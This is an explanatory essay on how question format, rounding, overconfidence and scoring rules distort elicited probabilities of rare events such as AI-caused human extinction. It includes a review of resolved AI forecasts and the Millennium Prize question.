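The institute then surveyed the same pool of people again using a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

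The first of these drops, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, is a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530. Between the two answers, respondents had learned only how rare some unrelated events are. Under Bayes' theorem, a change that large requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 800,000 against extinction.

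The institute switched from percentages to odds and added examples of rare events at the same time, so the survey can't show how much either change lowered the answers. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the repeat as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Separating these effects would require randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

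Both changes plausibly affect people's answers. People usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for elections and rain. Tiny probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages, since 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%. Respondents can see from the examples that answers like 1 in several million are acceptable.

A later follow-up suggests that the examples considerably influenced people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. He said this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they meant the risk was very low. On the second reading, they were ranking extinction below every event on the list, so the number they gave depended on which events the list's author had included.

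Neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% is what the public really believes about AI, so people can't rely on either figure to dismiss the risk or raise the alarm.

### How the question is worded

Wording also affects answers when the scale stays the same. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly gave them different versions of a question. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when it asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The two medians are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, because different people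 answered each version.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this pattern in 1994, finding that people judge an event more probable when its description suggests a specific way it could happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of someone who considers a war in the next three years less probable than a war in one particular year of the three. They recommend checking forecasts for such contradictions, especially when the probabilities are close to zero and nobody can test them against events.

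The number of options listed also affects the probabilities people give. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people start by giving each option roughly equal probability and then don't adjust far enough. Someone who sees "extinction" and "no extinction" starts near 50%, while someone who sees extinction from AI as one of ten possible outcomes starts near 10%. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, both starting points are much too high.

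Respondents may also replace a hard question with an easier one. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, calculated that this requires the death of 99.99994% of the population and guessed that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%. A loss of 99% would leave about 80 million people alive. If Grilo is right, some answers are too high for extinction, though they could still be reasonable for the disaster forecasters had in mind.

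### What the scale leaves room for

On a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, every probability below 1% falls within the first millimetre, so a respondent marking the line with a pencil can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. A slider that moves in whole percentages is worse, since it has no setting between 0% and 1%.

Such scales exist because they are quick and most people find them comfortable. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a method for getting several thousand probabilities from doctors for a model of oesophageal cancer. The method puts a description of each case beside a marked scale and groups related questions so that the doctors don't have to keep switching context. The paper cites research showing that most people are more comfortable expressing probabilities in words than in numbers. This trade-off is sensible when there are thousands of answers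 to collect and most are somewhere in the middle.

Large differences at the extremes can be hard to see in verbal answers, though. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Her number was about 40 times the superforecasters' median, and a listener who heard only that she was an optimist would probably have guessed something much lower.

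### Heaping on round numbers

People answering surveys rarely give probabilities like 3.7% or 0.2%. Their answers cluster on a few round numbers, mainly 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100%, a pattern statisticians call heaping. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied this pattern in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), using a large American survey of older people. They inferred how coarsely each person rounded from their answers to many questions. Some used any whole percentage near the ends of the scale, many used multiples of five, and a few used only 0, 50 and 100.

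A zero can therefore cover a much wider range than rounding to whole percentages would suggest. It covers everything below 2.5% if the respondent answers in multiples of five, and could cover anything below 25% if they use only 0, 50 and 100. Manski and Molinari suggest replacing each answer with a range based on the respondent's rounding habits. This requires one person's answers to many questions, which most p(doom) interviews don't provide.

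Another cause of the heap at 50% is that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). Such answers can badly distort averages for rare events. Fischhoff and colleagues reported in 2000 that American teenagers put their chance of dying in the next year at almost 20% on average, with many answering 50%, when the actual rate for their age was below 0.1%.

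Medians protect against a few stray answers of 50%, but heaping can make them shift sharply. If 49% of respondents answer 1% and 51% answer 5%, the median is 5%. If just two in every hundred respondents switch from 5% to 1%, the median drops to 1%. The public's 5% for extinction and the superforecasters' 1% are both values where answers usually heap.

In 2011, Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer tested a simple way to get more precise answers about small probabilities. They asked people for their chances of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if they did, on a linear scale from 0% to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a follow-up question with more options in that range. Fewer people ended at 0%, so some of the original zeros had been rounded. The revised answers also predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour better than the originals, which suggests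 that the extra precision was informative. Some people still chose zero despite the finer options. A few of the tournament's participants also entered exactly zero, which matters a great deal when forecasts are pooled.

### Small probabilities, ignored or overweighted

Morris explains that people usually treat a very small probability as if it were zero, but once someone asks them to think about it, they treat it as much larger than it is. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physical principle that measuring something can disturb it.

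The classic evidence is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on gambles. They found that people who know the probability of a prize often choose as if a small probability were larger. In 1992 they fitted a formula to such choices:

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ ÷ (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w* is the weight it receives in the choice. For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61. A 1% chance then gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 0.01% chance gets about 0.36%, which is about 36 times the stated probability.

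These weights differ from beliefs, because a person choosing a gamble knows that the chance is 1%. The weights can explain the survey results only if people also overestimate small probabilities that nobody has told them, and there is separate evidence that they do. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died annually from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as stroke, although they ranked the causes fairly well.

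If this carries over to extinction, the public's 5% probably overstates how likely people thought it was before the interviewer called. That doesn't show that extinction is improbable, because people also compress their estimates of real dangers, and a survey can only measure opinion.

### People who said they were certain

The bias described so far mostly moves people's probabilities towards the middle. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how often people are wrong when they say they are sure, and found a bias towards the extremes.

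In one experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that their answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the format. The researchers worried that people might have trouble with probabilities, so they asked a new group for odds instead. This group saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, chose which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and could give any odds that their answer was right.

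| Odds people stated | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | about 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | about 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% up to 99.9999% | about 85% to 90% |

The odds people gave were reasonable up to about 3 to 1. As the stated odds rose from 3 to 1 to 100 to 1, accuracy hardly improved. People who gave odds of a million to one should have said about 9 to 1.

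The researchers tried to eliminate this overconfidence by giving one group a lecture on odds and probabilities, with a chart for converting between them, but its members were still far too confident. They also offered people bets based on their stated odds. Most accepted, although the bets would have lost them money.

Later critics thought the questions were partly to blame for the overconfidence. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that experimenters tend to pick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong, and they found that overconfidence largely disappeared when they drew questions at random. Chance errors in reporting also contribute, because some of the people who state the most extreme odds overshot what they believed. Practice also matters. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather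 forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them get regular feedback, which nobody gets on forecasts of extinction.

These objections weaken the claim that everyone is overconfident about everything, but they do less to defend the extreme odds. An error rate of 10% at odds of a million to one is about 100,000 times too high, so trick questions would have to account for nearly all of the errors to justify those odds.

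People seem to have a rough sense of being unsure, fairly sure or very sure, but little basis for dividing "very sure" any further. This would reconcile the 1977 results with the extinction survey, because people would give large numbers when the format encourages them and keep to ordinary percentages when asked for a percentage. If so, a stated probability of 1 in a million is good evidence that a person considers something very improbable, but poor evidence that they consider it a thousand times less probable than something they put at 1 in 1,000.

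### Are experts and superforecasters less swayed?

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these topics and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament's results give this some support, since the percentage format didn't stop superforecasters from giving very small answers. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million.

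Another commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller in experts and still matter a lot. If the new format lowered the AI experts' 3% estimate by only a factor of a thousand, the estimate would become about 1 in 33,000.

No one had tested this when Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024. Karger said the institute hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or domain experts but might. He also described a large experiment on low-probability forecasts, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment had data from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute does not seem to have since published the full results or a test of the two formats on experts.

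Research on other professionals suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being influenced by how a question is asked. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians whose response scale had more options for small probabilities judged the patients to be less dangerous. Instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. These clinicians had more experience with similar cases than any AI expert has with extinction.

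Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal probabilities was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes eliciting probabilities from others, still showed it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the change of wording doubled the AI researchers' median. This is small compared with a factor of 750,000, though all of those researchers answered in percentages, without being shown a list of rare events.

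The tournament's participants also saw examples, in background material for the AI question that listed seven earlier estimates and surveys. Four of these gave 5%. The AI experts ended close to that, at 3%, but the superforecasters read the same list and ended at 0.38%. Without a group that didn't see the list, it's impossible to tell how much it influenced either of them.

It would be surprising if the question format changed superforecasters' probabilities by a factor of a million, but a tenfold change is plausible. Not knowing whether a tenfold change occurs is a serious gap in the evidence for someone deciding whether the risk from AI is closer to 0.4% or 0.04%.

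### Better ways of asking

The most direct remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally far apart. Steven Woloshin and colleagues published a version for medical surveys in 2000. It is an ordinary line from 0% to 100%, with a magnifying glass that shows the part below 1% on a logarithmic scale. Such a scale lets people record distinctions they already make, but it may also encourage new ones, because respondents tend to treat the middle of any scale as a typical answer. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in a million, the middle is 1 in 1,000.

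Commenting on Morris, Stan Pinsent suggested asking for probabilities in steps. The respondent first chooses an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrows it down. The interviewer can also restate the answers in another form. Someone who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

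Karger and colleagues propose a tool in which forecasters name the number of deaths that they think has a 50%, 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded, instead of choosing from fixed ranges. They also propose having forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds where somebody knows the right answer.

A ladder of reference events gives people something to compare with. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings were probably deadlier than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. After one example, her error had fallen from at least a factor of 20 to less than a factor of 2. Her estimate had also gone up, so reference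 events don't always push people towards zero.

It was only one guess, and Karger said he didn't know whether such examples help on average. Rodriguez also knew enough about stings and lightning to compare them. Reference events can also mislead. In the 1978 study of causes of death, Lichtenstein and colleagues told some people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor accidents each year, and told others that about 1,000 died by electrocution. The people who heard the smaller number generally gave lower estimates for the other causes.

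Pairwise comparison relies on people being better at ranking risks than at putting numbers on them. The interviewer asks whether the event is more or less probable than a reference event, then uses the answer to choose the next one. If the reference events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in a billion, four comparisons narrow the answer to a range whose top is about 3.5 times its bottom. Respondents don't have to type zeros, and contradictions are easy to spot. The institute planned to test the method, according to Morris. The method's weakness is that respondents have to understand both of the risks they are comparing. The lightning figure is one person's risk over a lifetime, while extinction by 2100 is a single event for everyone, and it isn't obvious how most people would compare the two.

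### IDEA and SHELF

Other remedies structure the whole elicitation process, an area in which Beard and colleagues credit conservation biologists with important innovations. One of the biologists' methods is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a practical guide in 2018. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion to bring out evidence and misreadings of the question, not to produce agreement. The experts then give a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these.

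Asking people for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate discourages them from fixing on one number. An expert who gives a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 50, with a best estimate of 1 in 1,000, provides much more information than one who gives only the best estimate, because the range shows how uncertain the expert is.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It also begins with private judgements and a discussion, but the group then agrees on a single answer. The facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing everything they said, and fits a probability distribution to their reply. The experts can keep their own opinions as long as they agree on what an outsider could reasonably conclude. A confident or senior member can sway the group, so the facilitator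 has to watch for this.

IDEA has the stronger test record. Anca Hanea and colleagues used it in a forecasting tournament on geopolitical events and found that estimates were generally better after discussion than before. Those questions resolved within months, and few had answers close to zero. Neither protocol has a comparable record for probabilities below 1%. Both should reduce misunderstandings and careless answers, but neither makes up for the lack of evidence about an unprecedented event. A group that agrees on 0.01% after a well-run workshop may still have reached that number because of the scale on its worksheet.

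### Do AI forecasters hedge?

Organisations increasingly get forecasts from language models, but early systems, at least, had biases of their own. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system on models of the GPT-4 generation. Compared with human crowds, it did worst on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge.

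Developers now correct for this after the model has answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners of one tournament for forecasting bots in late 2025 combined several forecasts, and lists recalibration and capping as other worthwhile adjustments. The usual recalibration multiplies the log-odds by a constant and adds another:

*new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b*

If *a* is above 1 and *b* is zero, every forecast moves away from 50%. With *a* at 1.5, a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%, and one of 0.1% becomes about 0.003%. Developers choose constants that would have improved forecasts on questions that have already resolved. Few of those questions have probabilities near 0.1%, so the adjustment is least reliable for extreme forecasts, whose odds it changes most.

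Capping makes extreme forecasts more moderate by setting a minimum and a maximum probability. If a developer limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%, the system will report 1% both for an event it would otherwise have put at 1 in 200 and for one it would have put at 1 in a million.

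## What scores and track records can show about extreme forecasts

To test whether an adjustment such as capping helps, developers score old forecasts against what happened. They use a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The two best-known rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, differ most for forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

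The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

*Brier score = (p − outcome)²*

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

*log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)*

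Lower is also better for the logarithmic score, which is measured here in nats, named after the natural logarithm. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.69 nats whether or not the event happens, while one who gives 1% to an event that then happens scores 4.6 nats.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, gives an example of an improper rule that rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would score 0.72 on average by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

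The table compares four forecasts of an event whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. It shows how much worse each forecast scores, on average, than a forecast of the true chance.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost (nats) | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
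| 1 in a million | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0.00000001 | infinite | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. If an event's true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the risk a hundredfold, but doing this on 2,500 such questions adds only about as much penalty as answering 50% on one question. Rounding down to zero adds an expected penalty about 10,000 times smaller than rounding up to 1%. Even if the event happens, a forecast of zero scores 1 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98, where lower is better. Under the log score, a single forecast of zero for an event that happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however accurate their other forecasts are.

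The log score still doesn't justify raising every tiny forecast to 1%. In the table, where the true probability is 1 in 10,000, forecasts of 1% and 1 in a million are both wrong by a factor of 100, but the average penalty for saying 1% is about 26 times as large. A forecaster who says 1% loses a little on almost every question, while one who says 1 in a million loses heavily on only about one question in 10,000.

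Metaculus chose the log score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%. A user who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 nats if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. The move raises their expected score only if their chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 255.

### Limits on extreme entries

Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, to avoid infinite penalties. On the site's main scale, where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast would earn 100, the worst possible score is −897.

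The limits make scoring workable but, like the caps on AI forecasts, they hide how low a forecaster's real probability is. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The combined forecast of 87 people was 0.1%, the lowest entry the site allows, which the page describes as "a 0% chance". The question resolved No, so the combined forecast scored 0.001 nats, while a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.051. The 0.1% forecast did better, but one such result is very little evidence that 0.1% was a more accurate probability than 5%.

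### How many questions a test would need

Short track records mostly measure luck. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions each. The site now adds scores of zero to any record shorter than 40 questions to bring it up to 40.

Forty questions are far too few to check claims of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a forecaster makes that claim on many independent questions, and a sceptic suspects that the events really happen 1 time in 100. By the rule of three, the chance of seeing no events in 300 questions is about 5% if the sceptic is right, compared with 74% if the forecaster is. A few hundred questions are therefore usually enough to detect a tenfold error. Detecting a twofold error takes about 10,000 questions, because it means distinguishing about 10 expected events from about 20, and either count can easily vary by several.

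*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, describes the American intelligence tournaments that first identified superforecasters. These tournaments asked just over 400 questions in four years, and at that rate 10,000 questions would take about a century. The questions also have to be independent, because a hundred people's forecasts of the same war can be checked against only one outcome.

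### Extinction forecasts that nobody can collect on

Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction, because any payment takes place in a world where extinction hasn't happened. In that world the best-scoring answer is zero, so someone who believes the risk is 20% and cares only about their score should enter zero, even under a proper scoring rule.

Even without this problem, the feedback would come too late, and Karger and colleagues add that good short-term proxies are hard to find. One workaround asks people to predict the probability that forecasters will give in five years, so that the question resolves while everyone is still alive. But this only tests whether people can predict later opinion, so a forecast based on a mistake would get a perfect score if everyone still made that mistake five years later.

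Another workaround is a bet that pays the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Such a bet can show whether someone's probability of doom is closer to 10% or 50%, but it can't measure extreme probabilities. A lender who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should ask for only one extra cent on $100, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary interest. A borrower who is 99.999999% sure of doom should be willing to promise $10 billion for $100 today, but nobody would take the promise seriously.

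### Taleb and Tetlock on tail risks

Philip Tetlock led the research that identified superforecasters. In a 2022 paper, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his coauthors Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo called that research a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. They were concerned with fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

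Tetlock and colleagues replied that this was never the goal. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts, and the organisers chose questions about events that seemed 10% to 90% likely. On those questions, superforecasting methods produced average Brier scores 25% to 70% better than the competition. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that they expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that they don't know how quickly. It might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events.

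But they don't think Taleb can do without probabilities either. If a worst-case story were enough to justify precautions, people could use one to veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, so somebody has to decide which stories are too improbable to act on.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of passing a threshold says little about the size of the loss beyond it. Let *X* be the number of deaths and *K* the threshold. The expected deaths from events above the threshold are:

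*K × P(X > K) + the sum of P(X > x) over all x above K*

A yes-or-no forecast can provide the first term. For fat-tailed quantities, P(*X* > *x*) typically falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵅ, and the second term is then 1/(α − 1) times the first. The second term is half the first when α is 3, ten times the first when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both wars and pandemics. Two people could therefore agree on a 2% chance of a pandemic killing more than a million people and still disagree enormously about the expected number of deaths.

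Errors grow in the same way when someone estimates a size from a probability. If a planner wants to know how large a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a tenfold error in the probability changes the estimated size by a factor of 10 to the power of 1/α, which is about 3 if α is 2 and 100 if α is 0.5.

The true expected loss is finite because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but the second term can still be much larger than the first. This is a serious objection to using the tournament's forecasts of a "catastrophe", which meant the death of at least 10% of humanity. The objection is weaker for forecasts of extinction. If only the people now alive count, no larger loss is possible, so the second term is practically zero and only the probability is unknown. The problem with the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction is that nobody has tested their forecasts of comparable events,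 as Tetlock and colleagues accept.

They also disagree about whether better probabilities help anyone. Taleb and colleagues doubt that raising the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change a decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 after raising the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both examples are reasonable, and the second is more relevant to near-certain forecasts because that increase multiplies the odds by 11.

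### AI forecasts that have resolved

The 2022 existential risk tournament included some short-term questions about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes. Three questions were about benchmark scores: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

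| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a log score of 3.8 nats and the experts 2.5. Their Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 make the two forecasts look much more alike.

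If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But the results weren't independent. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong for that reason, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate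 on AI but less accurate on green technology.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. The institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen can earn a good average score for years without any understanding of the risk.

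The most accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about extinction. If they had, their view would deserve more weight. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. These track records therefore give no grounds for choosing between a 0.01% forecast and a 25% forecast, though that doesn't make the two equally reasonable.

### The Millennium Prize question

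In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. So far it has recognised only one solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. Forecasters have often used the remaining problems to ask how soon AI will do original mathematics.

Most forecasters expected AI to take many years to solve a problem of this kind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date was about 2054. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the low forecasters thought such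 problems needed deep new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. As late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the solution shows the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) describes as the biggest open question in pure mathematics. Software has checked every step of that proof.

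Forecasters who gave AI a tiny chance of doing this by 2027 were badly wrong about AI, except where their low numbers reflected something other than their view of AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and said he had "pretty much ruled this out". He also gave 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median, and 80% for 2040.

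Mayland, who had read the prize rules, took "solved" to mean recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after its publication in a qualifying outlet, and mathematicians must also have generally accepted it. For the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were up. Even a forecaster who was certain that AI would solve a problem in 2026 should have given 2027 a probability close to zero.

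If the question depends on the institute's recognition, the events of autumn 2026 came too late to change the answer for 2027. A Navier–Stokes paper published the day after OpenAI's announcement would not complete the two-year wait until September 2028. Mayland's 2% would then have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, while a forecaster who foresaw the mathematical result but overlooked the two-year rule and said 90% would score 0.81.

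The Clay Mathematics Institute has shown no sign of hurrying. It responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute's position is that formal verification isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. Under the institute's full rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), it alone decides whether a solution has gained general acceptance.

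Even the outcome of the 2030 question could depend on the rules. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, but the Communications of the ACM reports that the two-year waiting period began only after other mathematicians published full explanations in 2007. The institute awarded the prize in 2010. If a paper came out in 2027 and the award again took three years, it would come in 2030, so a few months' delay at a journal could decide who had made the better forecast.

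Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off". That is true of it as a statement about what AI could do, but the forecast will probably score well if he was answering the panel's question.

Two Metaculus forecasts cannot be compared directly with the panel's 10% because their questions set different conditions. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A question by isinlor (2020) asks whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem, and the forecast stood at 38% in November 2025.

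### Confident forecasts of fast progress

People who expected rapid progress have also been confidently wrong, and for much longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still depended on radiologists in 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, but the company didn't start even a small service until 2025.

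None of the three gave a percentage. If they meant 99%, each failed forecast gets a log-score penalty of 4.6 nats, the same as for giving 1% to something that then happens.

Recent forecasts of fast progress have done better. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected AI to improve too slowly. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, whose predictions for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months to come true, by his estimate. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year to a year and a half. The Navier–Stokes solution came from OpenAI, about two months after that period ended. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

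Todd found that forecasts about the wider economy had been accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and still be right about how soon AI will affect the economy.

### What a few surprises prove

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should happen about once in every 43 such forecasts. The fewer forecasts a critic searched to find such a surprise, the stronger the evidence of bad calibration, because a good forecaster would rarely be surprised in a small set.

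When an event that a group called unlikely happens, it is weaker evidence against the group's calibration if a critic found it by searching many forecasts. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a group's low forecasts about AI are well calibrated, and sees a 20% chance that the real probabilities are five times as high. If the reader picks one forecast of 2.3% in advance and the event happens, the reader's confidence in the group's calibration should fall to 44%, because the event was five times as probable if the forecasts were too low. Suppose instead that a critic goes through 20 independent forecasts of 2.3% and reports that at least one of the events happened. The chance of this is 37% if the group is well calibrated and 91% if its forecasts are five times too low, so the reader's confidence should fall only to 62%.

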